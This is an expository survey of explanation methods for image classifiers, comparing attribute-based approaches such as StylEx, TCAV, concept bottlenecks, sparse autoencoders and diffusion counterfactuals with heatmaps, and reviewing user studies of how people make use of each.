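Even a heatmap that passes every faithfulness test shows only which region mattered, not which property of that region. For a classifier that tells cats from dogs, a more specific explanation might be that larger pupils would lower the probability of "cat" by ten percentage points. A discrete attribute explanation is a short list of such findings. It requires a set of separate properties, a way to detect or change each one, and a measurement of how each affects the output.

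Many of these explanations are counterfactual, which means they describe what the output would have been if the input had been different. People must be able to understand the difference. A random photo of a dog is a poor counterfactual for a photo of a cat because everything in it differs, and adversarial noise is a poor one because people can't see what changed.

### StylEx

*Explaining in Style* (2021), by researchers at Google, introduced StylEx, which uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to both find and change attributes. A GAN consists of a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real photographs. StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, whose generator takes its settings from a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Earlier work had found that a single coordinate often controls a single visible property.

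An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns nothing about the classifier, so it may leave out details that the classifier depends on. The StylEx researchers therefore include the classifier $C$ in the training. An encoder $E$ turns a photograph $x$ into a vector, and StylEx appends the classifier's output $C(x)$ to it. A learned linear step converts the result into style coordinates, from which the generator $G$ produces a copy of the photograph:

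$$x' = G\big(E(x), C(x)\big)$$

The training penalises copies that look artificial to the discriminator or differ from the original. A further penalty applies when the classifier responds differently to the copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[C(x') \,\|\, C(x)\big]$$

This term is zero when the classifier gives the copy and the original the same probabilities. The method is post-hoc because it doesn't change the classifier.

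The second stage is a search called AttFind. To explain "cat", it starts with photographs that the classifier did not label as cats. It shifts one style coordinate at a time, up or down, generates the altered image and records the change in the cat score. It then picks the coordinate and direction with the largest average gain, sets aside every photograph whose score rose by more than a threshold, and repeats the search on the rest.

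Suppose there are four dogs, the threshold is 1, and three coordinates raise the cat score by these amounts:

| | Pointed ears | Narrow pupils | Closed mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Dog 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Dog 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Dog 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Average | 2 | 1.63 | 0.45 |

AttFind picks pointed ears first and sets aside dogs 1 to 3. Only the closed mouth has any effect on dog 4, so AttFind picks it second and stops. It leaves out narrow pupils, which have the second-largest average effect, because the ears already account for the same dogs. The list is therefore a small set of attributes that covers the photographs, and an attribute missing from it may still matter to the classifier.

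For a single photograph, StylEx can rank the listed attributes by how much each one alone affects the classification. It can also add attributes one by one, choosing the most effective each time, until the classification flips. In one example, three changes to a diseased leaf each had a small effect but together made the classifier label it healthy, so testing them only one at a time would have underestimated all three.

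### How many attributes change a decision

The StylEx researchers explained seven classifiers, each at least 95% accurate. They covered cats and dogs, species of wild cat, perceived gender, perceived age, healthy and sick leaves, bird species, and a swelling of the retina caused by diabetes. For six of them, the researchers took 1,000 random images and counted how many changed class when they altered up to ten attributes:

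| Classifier | StylEx | StylEx without the classifier in training | Earlier selection method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Wild cats | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Retina | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The earlier method uses an ordinary StyleGAN2 and picks the coordinates whose values differ most between the labels. These coordinates may show how cats and dogs differ but have little effect on the classifier.

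Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference for faces but was essential for retinas. Without the classifier, the generator produced only retinas that the classifier labelled healthy, so there was no sign of disease to switch on or off. The researchers attribute the difference to how subtle and localised the evidence is in retinas and leaves.

The result is weakest for cats and dogs. Changing ten attributes flipped the classification of only a quarter of the images, and it took 40 to flip 94%. The researchers attribute this to the large visual difference between the two animals. Someone who reads just the top few attributes, such as ear shape and pupil size, therefore sees only a small part of what separates the classes for this classifier.

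To test whether people see the attributes as distinct, the researchers showed them four short animations, each of one attribute changing. The two on the left showed the same attribute, and people had to pick which of the two on the right showed it too. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With StylEx's top six attributes, people were right 96% of the time for gender (compared with 78% for the earlier method), 98% for age (85%), 93% for cats and dogs (65%), and 92% for leaves (91%).

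This test isn't enough, because an attribute can be easy to see and still have little effect on the output. People recognised the earlier method's leaf attributes almost as reliably as those from StylEx, but changing the earlier method's attributes flipped only 14.6% of the classifier's decisions.

In a second test, a different group described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the age classifier's top attribute. For all but one of the StylEx attributes tested, the descriptions had a word in common. This test covered only faces, cats and dogs, which people already have words for.

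### A vocabulary chosen in advance

StylEx finds attributes that people then name. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, or "testing with concept activation vectors", which starts from the names and looks for matching properties in the network. A user defines a concept such as "striped" with example pictures, which needn't come from the network's training data. For one test on dumbbells, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

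TCAV runs the striped pictures and a set of random pictures through the network and records the activations of one layer $l$. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector $v_C^l$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the boundary between them, so it points from "random" towards "striped". If $f_l(x)$ stands for the activations of picture $x$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network up to the score for class $k$, the picture's sensitivity to the concept is the directional derivative

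$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l$$

It gives the rate at which the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in the "striped" direction. The TCAV score for a class is the share of its pictures $X_k$ for which this number is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

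For example, a layer might have two activations, with the vector (0.6, 0.8) for "striped". Four zebra pictures have the gradients (2, 1), (1, −0.5), (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5). Their sensitivities are 2.0, 0.2, 0.7 and −0.2. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The first two pictures count equally, although the first has ten times the sensitivity of the second.

*Best of both worlds* (2021) explains that TCAV uses only the sign of the derivative because nobody knows in advance what size counts as large. It also objects that the derivative can saturate, like any other gradient, and so doesn't measure how much the concept contributed to the prediction.

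Even a set of pictures with nothing in common yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this check removed "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras. The concepts that passed included red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and, less reassuringly, "female" for aprons.

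Kim et al. tested TCAV against a known answer by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, varying the share of wrong captions between networks. A network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it had relied on the captions. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and for cucumbers the balance varied. TCAV's scores closely followed both patterns. This is good evidence for the method, though a caption and a picture are easier to tell apart than two properties of the same animal.

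Gulshad and Smeulders (2020), in *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples*, start from a longer vocabulary. Their bird dataset, CUB, lists 312 attributes for each of 200 species. From the features $\theta(x)$ of a trained ResNet-152, they learn a matrix $W$ that predicts the attributes:

$$A = \theta(x)\,W$$

They then add faint adversarial noise that makes the network misclassify the photograph, and compare the predicted attributes before and after. When a cardinal is misclassified as a pine grosbeak, for example, the attributes change from "crested head" and "red beak" to "plain head" and "black beak". They present the new attributes, called counter-attributes, as the changes needed for the bird to count as the other species.

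But the photograph still shows a red beak. Gulshad and Smeulders used an object detector to locate the attributes in the altered photographs, and it often missed the new ones or marked the wrong place. They take this as confirmation that the new attributes belong to the other species. The detector's failures also show that the noise changed the network's features but not the beak, so the experiment doesn't test how the network would respond to a bird that actually had a black beak.

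The attributes also come from a separately trained predictor. Classifying birds by the predicted attributes was 76.9% accurate, compared with 81.0% for the network itself. Under the weakest noise, the network's accuracy fell to 31%, while the accuracy of classifying by attributes fell by only about 20 percentage points. So for at least a quarter of the test photographs, the attributes still indicated the right species when the network didn't, and they can't explain the network's errors on those photographs.

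### Predicting through the attributes

A concept bottleneck model avoids this mismatch because it has no other route from image to prediction. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the model into two parts:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the image, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. In a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, one of the concepts is a bone spur. If a radiologist sees that a predicted spur is an artefact, they can correct its value, and the model computes a new grade. Changing a concept's value in this way shows exactly how it affects the model's output, but not what removing a bone spur would do for a patient.

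Such a model is not post-hoc, because Koh and colleagues resize a layer to have one unit per concept and train it on images that people have labelled with those concepts. The explanations therefore describe the new network, not the original, as with the VGGnet rebuilt for CAM. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. On CUB, with 112 of the attributes as concepts, the error rose from 17.5% for a standard network to 19.9% when both parts were trained together and about 24% when they were trained separately.

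Koh and colleagues also tried to read the bird concepts from the standard network with a linear classifier. The average error was 9.3%, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottleneck models. TCAV also looks for a concept along a straight line in the activations, so it could have the same problem if the network never learned the concept in that form.

Even in a bottleneck model, a concept score may not mean what its name suggests. To clean up noisy labels, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, even if its wings are out of view. A network can therefore learn to predict "black wings" by recognising a crow from its beak.

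*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes two ways in which concept names can mislead. First, a score can predict the label well without depending on the part of the image that a person would inspect. The audit tests for this by computing each score from small image patches and checking whether it peaks on the right part of the bird. Second, the prediction can use information that the named concepts don't express, which is called leakage. Some variants pass a whole vector per concept to the label predictor, and even a single score can encode extra detail in its exact value. The audit tests for leakage by trying to reconstruct the predictions from the visible scores alone.

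### Sparse features of vision transformers

Sparse autoencoders discover a vocabulary inside an existing network, without a list of names or an image generator. Single neurons in a vision transformer often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations $x$ of a layer as a combination of a few entries from a much longer list of features:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

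TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Because only a few features are active at a time, each tends to stand for something more specific than a neuron does.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports on about 6,600 such features, taken from a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2 and annotated by hand. In every layer, both the researchers and 16 people outside the field rated the features as easier to interpret than neurons, without knowing which was which. Early features responded to colours and lines, and later ones to object parts and whole objects. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with some features responding to things like the narrow space between two objects.

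The researchers find which features matter to a class by multiplying the gradient by the difference between a feature's activation and its median over the dataset. This resembles gradient times input, with the median as the baseline. Fel describes the same two steps in concept methods generally. One step extracts the concepts, and the other estimates their importance, implicitly with the methods used for heatmaps, so it can have the same faults as those methods. Here, ordinary gradients were noisy, and repairing them with LibraGrad raised the measured faithfulness for the ViT from 74.2% to 94.1%.

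That figure is the share of the class score that remains when the selected features keep their values and all others are set to their medians, averaged over selections of different sizes. It was 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP, compared with about 30% for a random selection of features. The links between layers were less certain. When the researchers removed the selected features in one layer, the selected features in later layers fell by a little over half on average.

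Removing a feature can also show whether the network depends on it. Freight cars in ImageNet often carry graffiti, and the ViT's "freight car" feature drew on separate features for graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers looked for misleading features like graffiti in seven classes and removed the one they found in each. The network became better at separating real members of a class from images that show only the misleading feature, with its score rising from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. The researchers had found each feature by studying a single image, but removing it helped across the class, so the network relied on it in other images too.

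A classifier can also use features of this kind as a bottleneck. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a new linear classifier on the named sparse features of an unchanged CLIP network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training photographs, waterbirds always appear on water and landbirds on land. The researchers sorted the five features examined for each class into "bird" and "not bird" by hand, so that they could remove either group.

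### Counterfactual images from diffusion models

Much recent work on counterfactual images replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. *FiRe* (2026) traces this work back to DiME, which uses the classifier's gradients to steer the process towards another class. A later method, ACE, starts from an adversarial change and uses the diffusion model to turn it into one that people can recognise. The edits look realistic but take a lot of computation. With *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) confine the changes to the regions that matter for the decision, and report that it runs more than 30 times as fast as the baseline.

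Making edits faster or more realistic does not separate the attributes they change. If the edited face has a beard, thinner hair and deeper wrinkles, the two images show that the combination changed the prediction, but not how much each attribute contributed. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) separates the attributes by combining a diffusion model with a concept bottleneck. Users switch named concepts on or off, and the model alters the image to match, with the aim of preserving everything else.

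*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) introduces DiffEx, a method that uses a vision-language model to write the list. Given a few images from a domain, such as faces, the model produces a hierarchy of attributes that runs from "mouth features" through "beard" to "goatee". An off-the-shelf diffusion editor adds each attribute to sample photographs, and DiffEx averages the classifier's scores for the edited photographs. It tests the broad groups first, keeps the few that score highest, and explores only their sub-attributes. This saves time, but DiffEx never tests an important sub-attribute if its group scores poorly.

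Kazimi and colleagues object that StylEx needs a new GAN for each classifier and a person to name every attribute. They also report that DiffEx found more attributes, such as "macular hole" for retinas and "leaf vein colour" for plants. But DiffEx's vocabulary comes from a model that had no access to the classifier, so the list is fixed in advance even though no person wrote it. DiffEx's editor doesn't learn from the classifier either, and StylEx failed completely on retinas when it was trained without the classifier. A large modern diffusion model may do better, but anyone using one to explain a medical classifier needs to check that its edits include the signs of disease that the classifier uses.

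### What can go wrong

A generator can also change more than it appears to. StylEx's training rewards copies that the classifier scores like the originals, whether or not people can see the features responsible. A coordinate that adds glasses could also add a faint texture, and the texture might be changing the score. The animation test wouldn't reveal this, since people would correctly report glasses. Editing the same attribute with a different tool and measuring the effect again would help to separate the effect of the glasses from that of the texture.

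Visible properties can be entangled as well. If beards are more common on older faces in a generator's training data, adding a beard may also add wrinkles. The measured effect of "beard" on perceived age would then include the effect of the wrinkles.

Lists can be incomplete for reasons other than length. AttFind discards any coordinate that raises the class score both when increased and when decreased, because it treats the effect as inconsistent. If a classifier labeled X-rays abnormal when they were either too dark or too bright, AttFind would leave out exposure despite its large effect. The 2025 study accepted sparse autoencoders that left up to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so its list doesn't name anything the network stores in that remainder. The researchers add that their annotations are partly subjective and that they may have missed subtle concepts.

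An attribute's name can also be wrong, or true but misleading. Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. Pinstripes ranked highest, so a high "CEO" score might reflect the presence of suits.

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, treat naming attributes as a separate stage that needs several kinds of expertise. They applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks on chest X-rays, photographs of the outer eye and photographs of the retina. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then examined the image pairs. Some attributes were established signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart. Others were not medical, though a panel of clinicians alone might have looked for a physiological cause. For example, underexposed X-rays raised the prediction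 of an abnormality, and eye makeup was linked to the prediction of low haemoglobin.

Lang and colleagues present the names as hypotheses and stress that the method isn't designed to establish causes in patients. Some hypotheses about the classifier are easy to test without the generator. For example, one could test underexposure by changing the exposure of other X-rays in software and checking whether the prediction changes.

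## Regions against attributes: what each can show and what people can do with it

Suppose that two species of bird differ only in their beaks. One has a long red beak and the other a short black one. A network could learn to tell them apart by colour alone or by length alone, and it would be equally accurate either way. Let $r$ be the redness of the beak and $l$ its length, each from 0 to 1. The score for the red-beaked species is then $f = r$ in a network that uses colour and $f = l$ in one that uses length. Both values are 1 for a typical red-beaked bird. If both networks treat a hidden beak as no evidence, editing its photograph gives these scores:

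| Edit | Network that uses colour | Network that uses length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Hide the beak | 0 | 0 |
| Paint the beak black, keep its length | 0 | 1 |
| Shorten the beak, keep it red | 1 | 0 |

A heatmap made by hiding regions depends only on the first two rows, so it marks the beak for both networks. Both heatmaps are correct, but they don't show which network uses colour. Elisha and colleagues recommend contrastive heatmaps for questions such as "Why this species and not that one?" A contrastive heatmap would leave out plumage that the species share, but it would still mark the beak.

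The gradient used to make a saliency map has separate values for red, green and blue, and their signs could show that a redder beak would raise the score. But Simonyan and colleagues keep only the largest absolute value for each pixel, so the map loses both the color channel and the sign.

The last two rows of the table amount to an attribute explanation, and they answer the question only because someone thought to include colour. If the list had contained "long beak", "hooked beak" and "crest", every edit would have left the first network's score unchanged, and the user would have learned that the list was incomplete but not which attribute was missing.

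### What attributes can express

Some properties have no specific location in a photograph. If a network separates two bird species by body size, overall colour or plumage texture, a good heatmap covers the whole bird in all three cases, so it doesn't show which property the network used. Other properties are spatial relations between parts. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) uses computer-generated animals made of eight blocks, whose species depends on where the legs are relative to the spine. Highlighting both the legs and the spine wouldn't show which arrangement belongs to which species. The animals were also deliberately made challenging for heatmaps, because their colour and the shape of their blocks occupy the same pixels.

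Absent features are also hard to detect by covering regions. A network might recognise a species partly by its lack of a crest. Covering the bare head with grey may leave the score unchanged, because a grey patch has no crest either. With an attribute editor, one can add a crest and measure the drop in the score.

A heatmap with positive and negative values may show that the beak in a photograph supports a class, but not whether a slightly redder beak would support it more. Editing an attribute, such as the beak's colour, shows both the direction and the size of the effect, at least for that edit. Researchers can repeat the edit on a thousand photographs and average the results even though the beak is in a different place in each, whereas averaging the heatmaps pixel by pixel would produce a blur.

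All this requires either collecting labelled examples, such as pictures of red beaks, or training a generator that can recolour a beak without also lengthening it.

### What heatmaps can reveal

A heatmap doesn't require a list of named attributes, so it can highlight a cause that nobody had thought to name. Fong and Vedaldi's masks covered a spoon in the photograph labelled "chocolate sauce". A person listing attributes for that class would probably have started with the colour of the sauce or the shape of the jar. In the bird example, a heatmap over the beak would show the user where to look for the property missing from the list.

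A heatmap applies to the photograph that the network classified. An attribute explanation from a generator describes how the network responds to generated images, so a fault in the generator can look like a property of the network. With a heatmap, the fill used to hide a region raises a similar problem, but one can hide the same region in several ways within minutes. Producing a Grad-CAM heatmap also takes far less computation than training a new generator for each classifier, as StylEx does.

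People can use each kind of explanation to check the other. If an editor shows a large effect for "red beak" but the heatmap highlights the branch, either the edit also changed the branch or one of the methods is wrong. A viewer can often infer the attribute from heatmaps, too. Someone who sees heatmaps over twenty beaks, along with the network's predictions, may notice that all the birds in one group have red beaks. This works if the difference is visible and doesn't coincide with another, the way beak colour and length do here.

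### SANE: a heatmap with an attribute

*Why do These Match?* (Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues, 2019) combines regions and attributes in a method called SANE, which explains models that score how similar two images are or how well two pieces of clothing go together. If a photograph contains only a necklace, a heatmap over the necklace is correct but uninformative. The model may have matched the necklace to a ring because both are golden, and the heatmap wouldn't show that.

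SANE first makes a heatmap $m$ for one image of the pair, preferably with RISE, by masking that image and recording how the similarity score changes. A separate network, trained on labelled images, predicts each attribute's confidence $\hat{a}$ and a map $n$ of where the attribute appears. During training, at least one of an image's true attributes has to have a map that resembles the heatmap. SANE then ranks the attributes by

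$$e = \phi_1\, \hat{a} + \phi_2 \cos(m, n) + \phi_3\, \mathrm{TCAV}$$

The second term measures how well the two maps agree, and the third measures how often the attribute raises the model's scores in general. Suppose all three weights are 1. If "shiny" has the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and "golden" has 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7, their totals are 1.1 and 1.8. SANE therefore selects "golden", although "shiny" is the more likely label for the image.

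Plummer and colleagues tested SANE on fashion photographs with 205 labelled attributes and on animal photographs with 85. To remove an attribute such as "striped", they replaced the image with others from the test set that were as similar as possible in every other attribute. They added missing attributes in the same way. These are the relative changes in the similarity score, in percent:

| How the attribute was chosen | Fashion, added | Fashion, removed | Animals, added | Animals, removed |
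|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 25.3 | −6.3 | 2.1 | −8.5 |
| TCAV alone | 28.0 | −8.5 | 3.4 | −22.0 |
| SANE without TCAV | 27.1 | −10.9 | 6.0 | −10.7 |
| SANE | 31.5 | −11.8 | 6.2 | −24.1 |

SANE's attributes have the largest effect in every column. But in the fashion data, adding a random attribute raises the score by 25.3%, so most of SANE's 31.5% probably comes from swapping the picture. For removal in the animal data, TCAV alone achieves nearly the full effect. TCAV's ranking is the same for every pair of images, so that result does little to explain why two particular animals matched.

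In the beak example, the heatmap would not help choose between "red beak" and "long beak", because the maps of both attributes would lie on the beak. The TCAV term could favour colour if TCAV can separate the two concepts in the network's activations.

### Segment Attribution Tables: heat per named part

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, address the problem of comparing many images. A segmentation model outlines named parts, such as "eyes" or "mane", in each photograph. A Segment Attribution Table, or SAT, then lists the average heat in each part. If $A$ is the heatmap and $M_i$ is 1 inside part $i$ and 0 elsewhere, the average is

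$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{\sum_{x,y} M_i(x,y)\, A(x,y)}{\sum_{x,y} M_i(x,y)}$$

An eye that covers 100 pixels and has a total heat of 60 gets 0.6, while a body that covers 10,000 pixels and has a total of 1,000 gets 0.1. A SAT therefore ranks parts by heat per pixel, so large parts don't rank high merely because of their size. Positive and negative heat within a part cancel out first. Hinns and Martens then take the absolute value, so strong evidence against a class looks the same as strong evidence for it.

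The researchers applied SATs to 100 photographs of chihuahuas classified by VGG16. The eyes ranked first, and the other leading parts were also on the face. The twelve parts came from a list that ChatGPT proposed and the researchers edited.

In a second experiment, they trained networks to separate horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs. When at least 15% of the zebras in training had one, the watermark ranked high in the table. The problem was hard to detect from accuracy at that point. Even when 25% had a watermark, the network's accuracy on clean and watermarked test photographs differed by only 3.6 percentage points. The gap later grew to 50 points, when the network relied on the watermark alone.

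Using named attributes helps here, because a method that clusters heatmaps by position would probably have put the four corners into separate groups. But Hinns and Martens had put "watermark" on the list themselves, in place of "neck". The experiment shows that a SAT can measure how strongly a network relies on a suspected cue, but not that a user who suspected nothing would find it. For the birds, a SAT would have a high value for "beak" but no row for the beak's colour.

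### CRAFT: heatmaps for discovered concepts

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, avoid a fixed list. They cut many crops from the images that a network assigns to one class and record the activations of a layer. If the matrix $A$ has one row per crop, they look for two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product comes close to it:

$$A \approx U W^{\top}$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in a crop. If a concept looks like a mixture, the method takes the crops that contain the most of it and repeats the procedure in an earlier layer. It estimates each concept's importance by varying the concepts and measuring how much of the variation in the output comes from each. Applying Grad-CAM to the amount of a concept instead of a class score gives a separate heatmap for that concept.

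ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap showed only where the evidence was. CRAFT found two concepts there, which the researchers named "dirt" and "ski pants" based on the crops. They note that dirt often appears in images of the class "shovel", and that people who shovel snow typically wear ski pants. In the beak example, the crops for the main concept would all show long red beaks, so a viewer still couldn't separate the effect of colour from that of length without editing a beak.

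### What people do with heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without special expertise to judge whether a network's label for a photograph was right. All of them saw the label and the network's confidence. Most also saw either a heatmap or the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. One of the heatmaps came from a detector that marks the most striking object and doesn't use the classifier at all. About half of the people judged everyday ImageNet photographs, and the others judged breeds of dog:

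| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet, correct judgements | Dogs, correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map from the object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the similar photographs beat Grad-CAM by 3.5 points, or about half a standard deviation between users. The differences between the three heatmaps were not statistically significant. For dogs, extremal perturbations lowered accuracy by 5 points, also about half a standard deviation, and the similar photographs lowered it by nearly as much. The researchers suggest that a heatmap of a dog often marks a large part of the body without pinpointing a telling feature. This is the same problem as in the beak example, and it is worse when viewers don't know the breeds.

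These averages give equal weight to easy, medium and hard photographs and include images altered to fool the network. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the unaltered ImageNet photographs to match the usual mix of difficulty, heatmaps did better. People who saw only confidence scores judged 84.8% correctly, and those who also saw heatmaps judged up to 88.8% correctly. But the detector's map was among the heatmaps that helped, so the gain didn't require information about the classifier.

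Eleven machine-learning researchers did the same task on ImageNet. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who used similar photographs averaged 76.7%. The groups are too small to be strong evidence on their own, but the difference is in the same direction as in the larger study.

Judging a label isn't the same as understanding the network, because someone who knows birds can reject a wrong label without any idea what caused it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, therefore tested whether people could predict the network's output. In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the network's predictions, with or without heatmaps. They then predicted its output for seven new photographs without heatmaps, so the heatmap couldn't give the answer away. The utility of a method is people's accuracy after training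 with it, divided by their accuracy after training without an explanation:

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The study had 1,150 participants, and the analysis of each task included about 240 of them. The first network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. After the last session, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its output with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for people who had not. The overall effect of the explanations was medium-sized ($\eta^2 = 0.089$, the share of variance attributed to them). For two families of plants whose leaves differ in details such as veins and edges, the effect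 was small ($\eta^2 = 0.042$), though three methods gave a significant gain. For kit foxes and red foxes, no method helped.

Colin and colleagues found that neither faithfulness, as measured by deletion, nor heatmap complexity predicted which methods helped people. Heatmaps were less useful where the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. People can easily tell snow from grass once a heatmap highlights the background. But if it highlights a fox's ears, they still have to work out whether the ears' width, shape or colour matters.

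That explanation fits the beak case well, but the evidence for it is a correlation across three tasks that also differ in network and in how much people already knew. Fel mentions another possibility, that vision models need to be brought closer to human reasoning before their explanations become useful. If the fox network relied on patterns that people don't perceive, showing a better region or naming a familiar attribute wouldn't help. No group in the study received attribute explanations, so the results can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

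### Recent studies of heatmaps

Studies from 2026 tend to use easier tasks. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed 43 people a heatmap and the part of the photograph it selected, and asked them to name the object. They then saw the whole photograph with its correct label and chose the clearest and most accurate explanations. Naming the object tests whether the selected part is recognisable. An object detector could do well on this task without any information about the classifier, as in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment.

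*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) comes closer to testing class-specificity. It used 50 photographs with at least two objects each, and 200 participants from 21 countries had to say which class the heatmap was for. A correct answer shows that the heatmap separates the objects, but it doesn't show which property of the object mattered.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate, from 1 to 5, whether a saliency map gave them enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Such ratings can't replace a test of understanding, as the user study of SANE illustrates.

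### Heatmaps and attributes on the same task

Plummer and colleagues showed people three images and asked which of two the model considered the better match for the third. Different people saw different explanations:

| Explanation | Fashion, correct | Fashion, found it helpful | Animals, correct | Animals, found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | | 42.0% | |
| Random heatmap | 66.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
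| RISE heatmap | 56.7% | 100.0% | 53.8% | 87.5% |
| Most likely attribute | 62.5% | 66.7% | 53.1% | 69.2% |
| SANE's attribute | 68.9% | 66.7% | 61.3% | 87.5% |
| Random heatmap and SANE's attribute | 65.8% | 75.0% | 59.2% | 66.7% |
| RISE heatmap and SANE's attribute | 70.0% | 55.6% | 52.5% | 62.5% |

In the fashion task, everyone who saw the RISE heatmaps found them helpful, yet they did worse than people with no explanation. People who saw SANE's attributes did better than those who saw the heatmaps in both tasks, by 12.2 and 7.5 points. Adding the heatmap to the attribute raised accuracy slightly for fashion and lowered it by 8.8 points for animals.

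The study is too small for firm conclusions. Its 59 participants answered 10 questions each, or about 84 answers per version. Even if all 84 had come from one task, the standard error of the difference between two versions would be 7 to 8 percentage points, so the lead of attributes over heatmaps could be due to chance. Plummer and colleagues present the results as support for SANE, but their main text reports no significance tests.

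Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a larger comparison. They trained some networks to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a hospital tag on X-rays, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For the human study, 200 people assessed classifiers of dog breeds and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each for use. Only one of the two groups received a warning about possible irrelevant cues. These are the median ratings:

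| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rejected the faulty network only when they had both TCAV and the warning. This is the best evidence here for attributes over heatmaps, but it applies to a cue that people already suspected. Without the warning, both SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median for the faulty network to 3, compared with 4 with no explanation. The heatmaps seem to have made people doubt the network, but not enough to reject it.

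The explanations themselves are part of the difficulty. A heatmap can mark the tag only if the image contains it, and it may mark the tag even when the network doesn't rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient heatmaps with an ideal one that marks only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. On X-rays of hands, the similarity was 0.65 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.56 for one that didn't. On photographs of dogs, the figures were 0.71 and 0.76. A viewer who trusted these heatmaps would often have wrongly concluded that a network relied on the tag.

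TCAV raised fewer false alarms, but it can only test for a cue that someone has included among its concepts. It also had trouble detecting background blur, even when the researchers tested for it explicitly.

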